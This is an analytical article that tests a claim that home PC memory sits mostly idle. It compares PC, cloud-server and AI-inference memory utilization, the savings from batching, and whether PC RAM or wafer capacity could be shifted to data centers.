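| Owner's day | Hours in use | Gigabyte-hours filled | Data moved | Hours running AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour on, 40% filled, no AI | 4% | 2% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 4 hours on, 60% filled, 1 hour of AI | 17% | 10% | 5% | 4% |
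| 10 hours on, 80% filled, 4 hours of AI | 42% | 33% | 18% | 17% |

Altman's phrase "of the time" suggests that he meant hours of use, as does his November remark, in GamesRadar+, that home memory is "sometimes off". Five percent of a day is 72 minutes, so by this measure his figure is too low for anyone who uses a PC for longer. But he was talking about people who want to run AI at home, and if he meant the hours they would spend running it, 5% is a reasonable guess for a casual user.

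The gigabyte measure depends on whether the owner switches the PC off or puts it to sleep, because DRAM keeps its power and contents during sleep. If the PC sleeps, the same 19.2 gigabytes hold data around the clock, and the result rises from 10% to 60% although nobody is at the keyboard for the extra twenty hours.

### The rebuttal in GamesRadar+

Duncan Robertson disputed the figure in an opinion piece for GamesRadar+ on 2 November 2026. Robertson was alarmed that Altman seemed to think people who buy and install memory use it only 5% of the time, and called this a "bold and dangerously inaccurate statement". In support, Robertson joked that if Altman has only used RAM in 5% of the gaming PCs he has tried to build, he can't have been very successful.

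The joke is partly correct. A PC needs RAM to start and uses it for as long as it runs, so the memory is in use for at least as many hours as somebody is using the PC. On the first meaning, this refutes the 5% figure for anyone who plays or works on a PC for more than 72 minutes a day (5% of a day). It doesn't affect the other three meanings, because a PC that is on all day can still leave half its memory empty, move little data and never run a model.

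Robertson then concedes that Altman surely "wasn't talking about active PC gamers like you and me" and says he more likely meant inactive or older computers whose memory data centers could use. That withdraws most of the accusation in the headline, which is about gaming PCs. It is also an odd guess, because people who plan to run AI at home are not leaving their computers unused.

Still, unused machines would pull down an average taken over all PCs. A household with the four-hour PC above and two unused old laptops uses its computers less than 6% of the time on average. If Altman meant an average like that, it does little to support his argument, because the unused laptops don't add to demand for scarce new chips.

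The piece also misreports what Altman said. According to Robertson, Altman thought it was terrible that RAM for gaming exists and wanted more of the supply to go to "training AI models in data centers". Altman was talking about inference and did not mention gaming. Robertson's quotation begins after the lead-in about local inference, which may explain the mistake. The difference matters because the case for sharing memory depends on users who want answers at different times, while a training run can keep its machines busy for weeks without any users.

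### What a running PC does with its memory

The operating system takes a few gigabytes as soon as a PC starts, and each open program takes more. Windows and Linux then use much of the rest as a cache, keeping copies of files the user has opened recently or will probably open soon, because reading them from DRAM is far faster than reading them from a disk. When a program needs the space, the operating system discards the copies immediately.

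The cache makes it hard to say how full a PC's memory is. Windows may report 60% in use while most of the other 40% holds cached files, so one person could call the memory 60% full and another nearly full. Losing the cached files only makes a program start more slowly the next time it opens.

Running out of memory for the programs themselves is much worse. The operating system first compresses data that no program has used for a while, then moves it to the solid-state drive and reads it back when a program needs it. DRAM responds in roughly a tenth of a microsecond, while a solid-state drive takes tens of microseconds or more. A game stutters when it has to wait for the drive, and a browser may unload tabs and reload them later.

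Graphics cards have their own DRAM. Modern big-budget games can use 10 to 16 gigabytes of it at 4K resolution with high settings, according to tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026), and they stutter or show textures late when the card has too little.

People therefore buy enough memory for the heaviest use they expect. A PC whose memory is 60% full on average may reach 95% when its owner opens a large video project, and anyone looking only at the average would count that extra memory as waste.

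### Hours and gigabytes in real PCs

In the research company GWI's worldwide surveys, which DataReportal publishes each year, internet users aged 16 to 64 have lately reported spending nearly three hours a day online on computers and tablets, or about 12% of the day. This is only a rough measure of home PC use, because it leaves out offline work and games but counts every computer and tablet a person uses. Someone who spends the day on an office laptop may use the PC at home much less. A PC used for a 40-hour working week is in use 24% of the time for work alone. Nvidia's figures for GeForce Now give only an upper limit. Most members play less than 14% of the time, and many could be below 5%.

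The best-known count of how many gigabytes of memory PCs have comes from a voluntary survey of players' hardware by Valve, which runs the PC game store Steam. Tom's Hardware (2025) reported that in March 2025, 43.1% of participants had 16 gigabytes and 32.9% had 32. By August the shares were 41.9% and almost 36.5%, according to OC3D's *32GB is quickly becoming the new standard for PC gamers*. 3DTested described a later survey in which the two shares were nearly equal, at 40.1% and 39.1%, even though memory prices had more than doubled in the preceding months.

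The trend then became harder to interpret. Khan (2026), in *Latest Steam Hardware Survey Shows A Spike In 16 GB System RAM*, reported a jump in the share of PCs with 16 gigabytes of RAM in March 2026, just after the Chinese New Year had distorted February's results. Buyers could have returned to PCs with less memory because memory was expensive, or the mix of people answering the survey could have changed. HotHardware also doubted the survey's finding that 25.9% of players have 16 gigabytes of graphics memory, since the most popular cards have less, and suspected that the survey sometimes mistakes ordinary RAM for graphics memory.

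Valve counts how much memory players have installed, not how much they use. Installed memory still affects utilization, which is the memory in use divided by the total installed. If a game, the operating system and a chat program together need 14 gigabytes, they fill 88% of a 16-gigabyte PC and 44% of a 32-gigabyte one, so a player who upgrades halves utilization without playing any less. Some games do need the larger size. Microsoft recommends 32 gigabytes for Flight Simulator 2024 and calls 64 ideal.

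A real PC could average 5% memory use, measured in gigabyte-hours. A 32-gigabyte machine reaches that average if it is used for two hours a day with its memory 60% full, or for less than three hours a day if it runs only a 14-gigabyte game.

Computer scientists measured how much office computers sat idle long before the present shortage. In the 1980s Matt Mutka and Miron Livny, at the University of Wisconsin, tracked 11 workstations for five months and found that their owners used only about 30% of the machines' capacity. That work led to the university's Condor system, which sent waiting jobs to idle workstations. *Availability and Utility of Idle Memory in Workstation Clusters* (1999), by Anurag Acharya and Sanjeev Setia, analyzed two weeks of records from two groups of workstations and found that on average more than half of the installed memory was available for other people's work. Those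 machines had little memory by present standards, and they belonged to professionals. Altman is right that personal computers leave a lot of memory idle, and they did so even when memory was much more expensive than it is now.

### Ordinary cloud servers

Data centers also fall well short of the memory "working 100% of the time" that Altman described in November.

In 2011, Google published a month of records from a cluster of about 12,000 machines. Charles Reiss and colleagues analyzed them in *Heterogeneity and Dynamicity of Clouds at Scale* (2012). Programs had reserved more than 80% of the cluster's memory at almost any time, but their average use over an hour was no more than about half of the total. Programmers ask for enough memory to cover peak use, much as PC buyers do.

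Microsoft has published more detail about Azure, its cloud business. Azure's customers rent virtual machines, which are slices of a server that behave like separate computers. *Pond* (Li, Berger and colleagues, 2022) measured 100 Azure clusters over 75 days and found two kinds of idle DRAM.

The first kind is stranded memory, which nobody can rent because customers have already taken all the processor cores on the same server. Stranding grows as a cloud company rents out more of a cluster's cores. On average, 6% of memory was stranded in clusters with three-quarters of their cores rented, and more than 10% in clusters with about 85% rented. In the worst 5% of cases at busy times, it reached 25%.

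The second kind is memory that customers rent but never use. About half of the virtual machines touched less than half of the memory their customers were paying for. If 10% of a server's DRAM is stranded and its customers touch half of the rest, only 45% of the DRAM is used, and that includes memory a customer needed for just a few minutes.

Researchers disagree about how serious stranding is. According to the survey *Next-Gen Computing Systems with Compute Express Link* (2024), Google researchers examined records from Google and Azure and concluded that simple methods of fitting virtual machines onto large modern servers leave hardly any memory stranded. *Aquifer* (2026) nevertheless calls stranding "a persistent and costly problem", and estimates that improving memory use by even a single-digit percentage would save hundreds of millions of dollars at the largest scale. Even if the Google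 result holds, better fitting reduces only the first kind of idle memory, not the memory that customers rent and don't use.

Li and colleagues also calculated that their system, which lets up to 16 processors in neighboring servers share a pool of DRAM, would reduce the amount Azure needs by 7%. That would save Microsoft a great deal of money, but it is small compared with the amount of memory that sits untouched.

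### AI servers

The closest comparison with local AI is a server that runs AI models. Its most valuable memory is the HBM attached to its graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. Most published measurements are of this memory, and they come largely from Chinese companies, which have been more willing than American ones to release them.

The oldest figures show low memory use. *Harvest* (2026) cites a 2020 record of 6,500 GPUs at Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, in which 68% of the machines used at most a fifth of their GPU memory. Those machines ran a mix of training and inference before ChatGPT was released, so they are weak evidence about today's services.

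*FlexPipe* (Lin, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives newer figures from two Alibaba clusters observed for two weeks. In the cluster that did only inference, an average of 43% of GPU memory was filled, and the processors were busy 17% of the time. Both figures were somewhat higher in the larger cluster, which also trained models. To avoid running short when demand jumps, companies that run such clusters typically keep about 75% of their historical peak capacity switched on at all times. Lin and colleagues built software that rearranges a model across GPUs as demand changes, and when they put it into production, this permanent reserve fell to 30% of the peak.

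*gKSM* (2026) found similar levels for single models on Alibaba's cloud, and explains why memory use appears higher than processor use. A model's parameters stay in GPU memory even when nobody is using the model. Half-full memory on such a server may hold little besides an idle model, just as a sleeping PC's memory still holds open browser tabs.

The highest figures come from Ant Group, the Chinese payments company. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, studied two weeks of requests to its platform for AI agents, which runs on more than 10,000 GPUs. Weekday utilization averaged 74.8% in the daytime and 61.4% at night.

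| Servers | GPU memory filled | GPU utilization | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, inference only | 43% on average | 17% on average | Lin and colleagues |
| Alibaba, training and inference | 51% on average | 24% on average | Lin and colleagues |
| Alibaba, single models | about 50% on average | about 20% at peak | *gKSM* |
| ByteDance | 42%, or 48% with better sharing | not given | *Harvest* |
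| Kalos, a cluster for developing language models | over 75% on half of the GPUs | not given | *Harvest* |
| Ant Group, AI agents | not given | 75% by day, 61% by night | Zheng and colleagues |

The two columns of percentages measure different things, and GPU utilization is a poor guide to memory use. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) warns that a GPU can appear busy without doing much useful language-model work. A low reading can also mislead, since the processors may be waiting for data while the memory is busier than the percentage suggests.

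Ant Group's night-time figures are a good example of the first problem. Requests fell to 17.6% of their daytime level, but utilization fell only from 74.8% to 61.4%, so GPUs were busy for nearly five times as long per request at night as during the day. Batching probably explains part of this. A GPU has to read the model's parameters for each step however many requests it is answering, so it stays busy at night while producing far fewer answers. Night-time requests may also have been heavier, or other work may have been running on the same chips.

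### When a data center behaves like a home PC

Some data-center memory is as idle as Altman believes home memory to be. *C2CServe* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined three weeks of requests to 89 models at Alibaba. Among the models that received any requests, the median one was in use during only 4% of the hours. If Alibaba gave such a model its own GPU, the GPU's memory would be used about as rarely as the home RAM in Altman's example. ChatGPT's main models are obviously busier than these, most of which are specialized models that few people use.

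Luo and colleagues also found that total demand was much smoother than demand for any single model, as Altman's argument requires. Bursts of requests for different models did not coincide, and one model's peak often fell in another's idle period. A company can take advantage of this only if the models share GPUs, which is awkward because loading a large model into GPU memory takes time. Luo and colleagues' system keeps the unpopular models in the server's ordinary DRAM, and the GPU reads them from there. This frees the HBM, but the idle models still occupy DRAM.

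Research clusters often reserve a whole GPU for one scientist's job, and nobody else can use it until the job ends. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) monitored one such cluster. More than 70% of jobs used less than a fifth of the GPU's memory, and half of them kept its processors less than 5% busy on average. Those GPUs were in a data center, but each had one user at a time, as a home PC does.

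Even on a shared GPU, an operator can set aside too much memory. For each conversation, a language model needs memory called the key-value cache, which grows with the length of the text. Operators often configure every copy of a model for the longest text anyone might send. *Dual-Pool Token-Budget Routing for Cost-Efficient and Reliable LLM Serving* (2026) reports that short requests, which make up more than 80% of the traffic, then use less than 5% of the space allotted to them. In its example, a GPU with room for 16 conversations at the longest setting could hold 128 at a shorter one. These figures probably overstate the waste in practice, since vLLM, the widely used serving software the paper discusses, can allocate memory in small blocks as a conversation grows.

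Altman's figures, 5% at home and 100% in a data center, imply a twentyfold difference. The share of gigabyte-hours used is a fairer comparison because it applies the same measure to both places. The PC that is on for four hours a day uses 10% of its gigabyte-hours, while the two clusters Lin and colleagues measured use 43% to 51%. The data center's share is therefore four or five times as high, or nine or ten times as high if the PC is on for only two hours. OpenAI may well beat Alibaba's averages, since it serves a few very popular models to a very large number of people, but none of these measurements comes from its servers.

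## Whether running a model at home wastes memory

A home computer can fill its memory with a language model and run it constantly, yet still produce far fewer answers per gigabyte than a data center. Hundreds of people can use one copy of a model at once in a data center, while a copy at home usually has one user. Utilization figures don't reflect this difference because they measure only how much memory holds data or how often the processors are busy.

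### What a running model keeps in memory

A model's weights take up the same amount of memory however many people use it. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, or 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, a common choice for home use.

Each conversation also needs its own key-value cache. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes lists of numbers called keys and values. To produce the next token, each layer compares the latest token with the keys of all the earlier ones, and draws more on the values of those that match closely. The software saves the keys and values in the cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

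The size of the cache follows from the model's dimensions. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers. Each layer saves 8 keys and 8 values per token, and each of those is a list of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, one token takes

80 × (8 + 8) × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes,

or about a third of a megabyte. A conversation of 8,192 tokens, roughly 6,000 words, takes 2.7 gigabytes. One of 131,072 tokens, about the length of a novel, takes 43 gigabytes, which is more than the 4-bit weights.

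The processor has to read the whole cache, as well as the weights, for each token it produces. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) describes this movement of data as a major part of the work of generating text. For a single user, it usually determines the speed. The weights and the cache for the short conversation total 37.7 gigabytes, so a PC with two sticks of DDR5-5600 (89.6 gigabytes a second) can produce at most 2.4 tokens a second. That is slower than most people read, and a 500-token answer would take at least three and a half minutes. In the long conversation, the limit is about one token a second. An Apple M4 Max, whose memory moves up to 546 gigabytes a second, could produce about 14 tokens a second in the short conversation.

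### One copy for many users

Data centers get around this limit by batching. The processor reads the weights once and uses them to produce a token for every conversation in the batch. Each user still needs a separate cache. If W is the size of the weights, K the size of one user's cache and N the number of users the data center serves together, then

memory per active user = W/N + K.

At home N is 1, so the short conversation needs 35 + 2.7 = 37.7 gigabytes. In a batch of 32 it needs 35/32 + 2.7 = 3.8 gigabytes, about a tenth as much. This example assumes all 32 people are active at the same moment, so the saving is in addition to whatever the data center gains from users being active at different times.

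The formula also gives the amount of data the processor reads for each token, so batching gets more text out of the same chip. Nvidia's H200, a data-center GPU, has 141 gigabytes of HBM that moves 4,800 gigabytes a second. One user alone could get up to 127 tokens a second. Each of 32 users in a batch could get about 40, or nearly 1,300 in total. The chip produces ten times as much text, though each user waits three times as long. The H200's advantage over a PC is much larger than tenfold, but this is partly because HBM is far faster than PC memory, and a gigabyte of HBM takes more factory capacity to make.

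Long conversations reduce the saving, because K does not shrink as N grows. At 131,072 tokens, each of the 32 users needs 44 gigabytes in a data center, compared with 78 at home. One H200 has room for 39 of the short conversations but only two of the long ones. So someone who uses a model like Llama 3.1 70B at home to work on book-length documents takes up less than twice the memory that a data center would.

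### Mixtures of experts

Llama 3.1 70B is a dense model, which means it uses all its parameters for every token. Most large open-weight models of 2026 are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. All the experts have to be in memory because the router may select different ones for the next token, but the processor reads only the selected ones.

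DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a good example because its specifications are public. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, states that the model has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them per token. Its weights, mostly stored at 4 bits, take up 160 gigabytes. According to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, its cache grows by 6.72 kibibytes (about 6,900 bytes) per token, 2% of the figure for Llama 3.1 70B. DeepSeek limits this growth partly by merging the saved entries of several tokens into one.

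The formula gives these amounts of memory per active user:

| Model | Conversation | Alone at home | In a batch of 32 | In a batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, 4-bit | 8,192 tokens | 37.7 GB | 3.8 GB | 2.8 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 4-bit | 131,072 tokens | 78.0 GB | 44.0 GB | 43.1 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 8,192 tokens | 159.7 GB | 5.0 GB | 0.7 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 131,072 tokens | 160.6 GB | 5.9 GB | 1.5 GB |

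Long conversations barely strengthen the case for home use here. At 131,072 tokens, a data center that processes 32 conversations at once needs one twenty-seventh as much memory per user as a home PC, and one that processes 256 needs about a hundredth. Switching from the dense model to DeepSeek's multiplies the memory a home user needs by two to four, but greatly reduces what a data center needs for each long conversation.

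Newer designs shrink the cache further. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a successor to V4-Flash that shares its cache across layers and stores it at 4 bits. Raschka lists less than half as much cache per token for it as for V4-Flash, although the main part of the model has grown to 552 billion parameters. According to Raschka's *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*, Google's Gemma 4 also reuses keys and values across layers. But some developers still use large caches, and a 295-billion-parameter model that Tencent released in April 2026 needs as much cache per token as Llama 3.1 70B.

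Almost no home has enough memory to run the largest open-weight models. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's description of its own model, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. hfviewer's *Kimi K3, previewed* (2026) reports 4 bits per parameter, so the weights need at least 1,400 gigabytes, as much memory as 44 desktops with 32 gigabytes each. If a thousand people shared the model in one batch, each would need about 1.6 gigabytes for the short conversation.

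Mixtures of experts do have a speed advantage at home. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reads roughly 7 gigabytes of weights per token, so a PC with enough ordinary memory could produce up to 12 tokens a second, nearly five times the limit for the dense model. Batching also saves less reading than it does for a dense model, because different users' tokens need different experts. V4-Flash selects 6 of 256 experts in each layer. If it selected them at random, a batch of 32 would use about 53% of the experts at every step, and reading per token would fall less than threefold. A batch of 256 would cut it about twelvefold.

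Calculations based on idle time understate how much the operator's size matters. A university with 50 people active at once would get nearly all of the memory savings with V4-Flash, but its chips would read over three times as much data per token as those of a company running batches of 256.

### Measured comparisons

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) compared the same models running on local and data-center hardware. The team, mostly at Stanford, tested more than 20 models that a well-equipped personal computer can run. They used about a million questions that each called for a single reply, nearly half of them from real ChatGPT conversations. They measured accuracy against power and energy rather than memory, so the main results bear on Altman's argument only indirectly.

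When each chip handled one request at a time, Nvidia's B200, a data-center GPU, achieved 1.4 times the accuracy per watt of an Apple M4 Max. Its accuracy per joule, which also accounts for how long an answer takes, was 1.6 to 2.3 times the M4 Max's. Another data-center chip, from SambaNova, achieved 6.5 to 7.4 times the M4 Max's accuracy per joule.

But data centers rarely handle one request at a time. When the team gave the B200 64 requests together, its accuracy per joule rose 11- to 20-fold. Together, the two experiments imply that a B200 with a full batch has about 28 times the accuracy per joule of the M4 Max on Qwen3-8B, a small dense model from Alibaba, and 31 times on gpt-oss-120b. In *No, local models will not win*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke similarly estimated that people use "something like ~30x the resources" when they run a model locally. He based this on the effects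 of batching and the specifications of gaming and data-center GPUs.

Both estimates leave out the rest of the data center. Yang and Armour cite Google's finding that serving its models takes about 1.7 times the energy of the active AI chips, counting the host computers, idle capacity and cooling. Applying that factor to the B200 and no overhead to the Mac still leaves a 16- to 18-fold difference.

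The B200 experiment also comes close to measuring answers per gigabyte. With Qwen3-8B, the energy per answer fell from 6,449 joules to 548, while the chip's power draw rose from 255 watts to 883. The chip must therefore have answered about 40 times as many questions in the same time, with the same memory.

Yang and Armour, at the University of Oxford, made a similar comparison in 2026. They first kept a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips fully loaded, with requests always waiting, and then sent it one request at a time. With single requests, the server produced one-eleventh as many tokens per second on average, and each token took 6.6 times as much energy. The energy ratio ranged from 2.9 to 18.5 across seven setups and two sets of math and coding problems.

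The hardware makes less difference. The two researchers also tested the DGX Spark, a small Nvidia desktop with 128 gigabytes of memory. When it handled many requests at once, it used about 1.4 times as much energy as Nvidia's GH200 server chip for the same work and took much longer. A desktop that serves a whole office can be fairly efficient, and most of the waste at home comes from having a single user.

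*Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) compares large open-weight models on a Mac Studio with closed models in the cloud and estimates a smaller gap, with the cloud using 3.7 to 6.4 times less energy per query. This evidence is weaker because the cloud figure is an estimate from other literature and the models on the two sides differ. The Mac had 512 gigabytes of memory and handled one request at a time, which is the kind of use Altman criticized.

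### Compression

Storing each parameter in fewer bits saves memory with little loss of quality. Saad-Falcon and colleagues reduced eight models from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, and each step lowered accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points. On a test of graduate-level knowledge, Qwen3-14B at 4 bits scored 49.0%, slightly better than Qwen3-4B at 16 bits, even though its weights need less memory (about 7 gigabytes, compared with 8). Yang and Armour found that the developers' own 8-bit versions lost almost no quality compared with the 16-bit models and used about a quarter less energy.

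Compressing the weights narrows the gap between home and data center, because a home user has to hold all of them. With Llama 3.1 70B, the short conversation needs 20 times as much memory at home as in a batch of 32 when the weights are stored at 16 bits, and 10 times as much at 4 bits. Compressing the cache widens the gap again, because the cache makes up most of a data-center user's share once the weights are compressed. If the operator also stores the cache at 4 bits, the conversation again needs 20 times as much memory at home.

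Home users benefit from smaller caches too, but mainly with small models. The Kaitchup, a newsletter about running AI on a budget, gives the example of a small model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that needs 54,144 bytes of cache per token. The cache for a 32,000-token conversation takes about 1.8 gigabytes, which a PC can easily spare.

### Half-empty servers

The formula W/N + K assumes that the batch is full, but operators keep capacity in reserve for busy periods. Suppose a server has about 121 gigabytes of memory, enough for 32 short conversations with Llama 3.1 70B. If 16 people are using it, each accounts for 7.6 gigabytes, and the saving over a home machine falls from tenfold to fivefold. With eight users, the saving falls to two and a half times.

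If the operator reserves space for 32 conversations of 131,072 tokens and only 16 people use the server, it holds 88 gigabytes per active user, more than the 78 that each would need at home. This comparison favors home machines because it counts the server's idle places but not the hours when a PC's owner is away. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, a 32-user server needs only about an eighth as much memory per active user as a home machine, even when three-quarters of its places are empty.

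Batching also does little for unpopular models, such as the rarely used ones that Luo and colleagues found at Alibaba. If two people in the world want a certain model this evening, a data center that keeps a separate copy ready for them saves little or no memory.

### What a home-size model can do

The models that people run at home are much smaller than Kimi K3. The table shows the sizes of several open-weight models and the maximum speed at which a PC could run each from ordinary memory at 89.6 gigabytes a second. These figures ignore the cache and assume that the parameters in use take up an average amount of space, so real speeds would be lower.

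| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Weights | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | 14 GB | 38 tokens a second |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 4-bit | 70 billion | 70 billion | 35 GB | 2.6 tokens a second |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 8-bit | 35 billion | 3 billion | 37 GB | 28 tokens a second |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 65 GB | 31 tokens a second |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 160 GB | 12 tokens a second |

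Saad-Falcon and colleagues reported that local models could handle 88.7% of their questions. They counted a question as handled if any of more than 20 models answered it correctly, though a user couldn't know in advance which model that would be. The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, handled 71.3%, up from 23.2% for the best local model of 2023. An answer to one of the ChatGPT questions counted as correct if another AI model judged it at least as good as the answer from Qwen3-235B, a larger open-weight model. The best local model's score was 88.9% on those questions and 64.9% on a large set of reasoning problems.

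People mostly ask AI models everyday questions. *Intelligence Per Watt* (2025), a summary by Hazy Research, the Stanford lab behind the study, cites ChatGPT data in which 77% of requests were for practical guidance, information or help with writing.

The study's detailed results suggest that extra memory improves scores on such questions only a little. Averaged over four sets of questions, gpt-oss-20b scored 66.7% and gpt-oss-120b 72.0%, while the best closed model of the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 80.3%. The larger gpt-oss model scored about five percentage points higher than the smaller one but needs over 50 gigabytes more memory. The smaller one fits in memory many PCs already have. These models date from 2025, and newer ones of the same size are better.

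A phone can use less energy per question than a data center chip. In the same study, an iPhone 16 Pro with 8 gigabytes of memory used about 350 joules per question running Qwen3-4B at 4 bits, while a B200 used 548 joules running Qwen3-8B with 64 requests at a time. The phone's model was half the size and less accurate, and it took 37 seconds per question.

The team then simulated a day of 80 million questions, sending the easier ones to small models on M4 Max computers and the rest to Qwen3-235B in a data center. If the system chose correctly 80% of the time, it used 64% less energy than sending everything to the large model. But as the researchers acknowledge, most of the saving came from using smaller models. A data center could run those too. Goedecke objects to local AI in general on these grounds, arguing that people who want to save resources should use small models through a cloud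 service. The simulation counted energy, computation and money, but not the memory in the M4 Max computers, and Altman's argument was about memory.

Goedecke also doubts that small models will satisfy people, however good they become, because most people use the strongest model they can afford and expect more as that model improves. He accepts that local models suit people who value control over their own system or have unreliable internet, particularly if they mostly use the models for chat.

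### Long agent tasks

AI agents, which use tools and work through a task in many steps, strain home computers more than chat does. *AgentStop* (2026) notes that a model often has to generate tens of thousands of tokens for tasks such as coding, and that its input can be ten times as long. Generating 20,000 tokens would take more than two hours with Llama 3.1 70B in ordinary PC memory, and at least nine minutes with gpt-oss-20b.

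Local models can also give worse results. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenJarvis* that replacing Claude Opus 4.6, a leading cloud model, with the local model Qwen3.5-9B in two popular agent programs cut accuracy by 25 to 39 percentage points. Much of the loss came from prompts, tool descriptions and settings that suited the original model. When the team used cloud models to redesign the whole setup around local ones, the local versions came within 3.2 points of the best cloud model on average over eight benchmarks. The finished agents ran entirely on the user's device, so someone willing to do that work, or copy the result, can run good agents without a data center, though they would still need enough memory for their own model.

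The 2025 study also included a small test of agents on 80 command-line tasks. MiniMax-M2.5, a large mixture-of-experts model, solved 37.5% of them on an M4 Max with 128 gigabytes of memory and 39.7% on eight H100s. The Mac used nearly three times as much energy and took 11 times as long.

Long tasks make data centers less efficient too, because each agent's cache keeps growing and leaves less memory for other agents. Yang and Armour let four models write up to 128,000 tokens per answer. By the last part of the longest answers, the servers could run 19% to 37% as many conversations at once as at the start, and each token took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy.

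A home user can also batch work by running several agents at once, since they share one copy of the weights. With eight agents, Llama 3.1 70B and short conversations, memory use works out to 7.1 gigabytes per agent, less than twice the 3.8 gigabytes per conversation in a data center's batch of 32. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it is 20 gigabytes per agent, which is four times the data center's figure but an eighth of what a single conversation needs at home.

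## Whether PC memory could be moved to data centers

A data center can use a gigabyte of memory to produce far more answers than a home PC can. But the memory Altman complained about, "sitting in their own computer", is the hardest to move. Memory makers can much more easily redirect future production to data centers, and they did so throughout 2026.

### Memory already in PCs

Owners can't remove the memory from many laptops. Manufacturers solder low-power DRAM (LPDDR) to the circuit boards of most thin laptops, and Apple mounts it in the same package as the processor. A workshop can remove a soldered chip with hot air, but then has to clean it, put new solder on it and test it. Even then, an ordinary server has nowhere to put a loose chip.

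Desktops and thicker laptops use modules, small circuit boards that plug into a slot. These can be removed in seconds but don't fit most servers. A DDR5 server module has its notch in a different place from a desktop module and runs on 12 volts instead of 5. It has an extra chip that relays the processor's commands, so one server can control more memory. It also has extra DRAM, typically 8 check bits for every 32 bits of data, which lets the server find and correct bits that flip by accident. Most home PCs lack this error correction. Their owners can tolerate a rare crash, but an operator with millions of chips would see such errors constantly.

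HBM differs even more from PC memory. Its chips have vertical wires running through the silicon, and the factory bonds the chips together, so nobody can turn a finished PC chip into HBM. At best, old PC memory could become ordinary server memory, which AI companies do use. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) reports that inference services are moving part of their cache into this kind of memory.

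Home PC modules also have small capacities. A server with 24 memory slots holds 1,536 gigabytes with 64-gigabyte modules, but only 384 gigabytes with the 16-gigabyte modules common in PCs. Even if PC modules fitted in servers, they would take up four times as many slots for the same capacity.

High prices have at least made used memory worth collecting. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, a 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit sold for about $392 in August 2026, compared with $110 to $140 a year earlier. At half the new price, a used 16-gigabyte stick would sell for nearly $100, more than enough to cover postage and testing. But the natural buyer is another PC owner, who can use the stick as it is.

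The best-documented reuse of old memory in servers takes it from other servers. *Designing Cloud Servers for Lower Carbon* (2024), by Jaylen Wang, Daniel Berger and colleagues, describes prototypes for Microsoft's cloud that contain DDR4 modules from retired machines. Current server processors accept only DDR5 in their own slots, so the team attached the old modules through Compute Express Link, a connection that gives a processor access to more memory, with some added delay. The team wanted to cut carbon emissions, and the work predates the shortage. A cloud company that retires its servers already owns thousands of identical modules with error correction, while anyone collecting memory from home PCs would receive a mixture of sizes, speeds and generations, one or two sticks at a time.

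### The price of HBM in PC memory

Memory makers can shift wafer capacity from PCs to data centers because PC memory, server memory and HBM share production lines. The shift happens before the chips are made, when a maker decides what to print on each wafer.

DRAM used in PCs could go into ordinary server memory with little loss, because the chips are much the same, though error correction requires up to a quarter more of them. Some AI servers even use the low-power type found in laptops and phones. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) reports that demand for AI servers raised shipments of low-power DRAM and large server modules as well as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and that memory makers gave most of their added capacity to servers.

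HBM takes much more wafer capacity per bit than ordinary memory. In *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, cited a "3-to-1 trade ratio with DDR5", meaning that a factory gives up three bits of ordinary memory for each bit of HBM. He added that the ratio rises with each generation. Otto (2026), in *Micron*, reported that by May 2026 another Micron executive was saying "more than three times". In November, Sean (2026), in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*, gave a range of three to four.

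Forecasts by the market research firm TrendForce allow a check that doesn't depend on Micron. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) expects HBM to take about 22% of DRAM wafers by the end of 2026 but to supply only 9% of the bits. The remaining 78% of wafers supply 91% of the bits. HBM therefore needs

(22 ÷ 9) ÷ (78 ÷ 91) = 2.9

times as much wafer capacity per bit as other DRAM. The same calculation gives about 2.5 for the end of 2025 and 2.9 for 2027. Three to one is a fair figure for now, though the newest HBM may already need more.

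The main reason is that HBM is built for speed. DRAM stores data in banks, blocks that can work in parallel. Raghu Sreeramaneni, an HBM designer at Micron, said at a conference in August that a chip of the latest type, HBM4, has 256 banks, while a DDR5 chip has 32. The extra banks need more data paths and power lines, which take up space, as do the vertical wires. In return, Tom's Hardware reports, one HBM chip of the previous generation can deliver 256 gigabytes a second, compared with about 8 for a DDR5 chip. Stacking also wastes some good chips. If each of 12 layers had a 98% chance of surviving the process, only 78% of the stacks would work.

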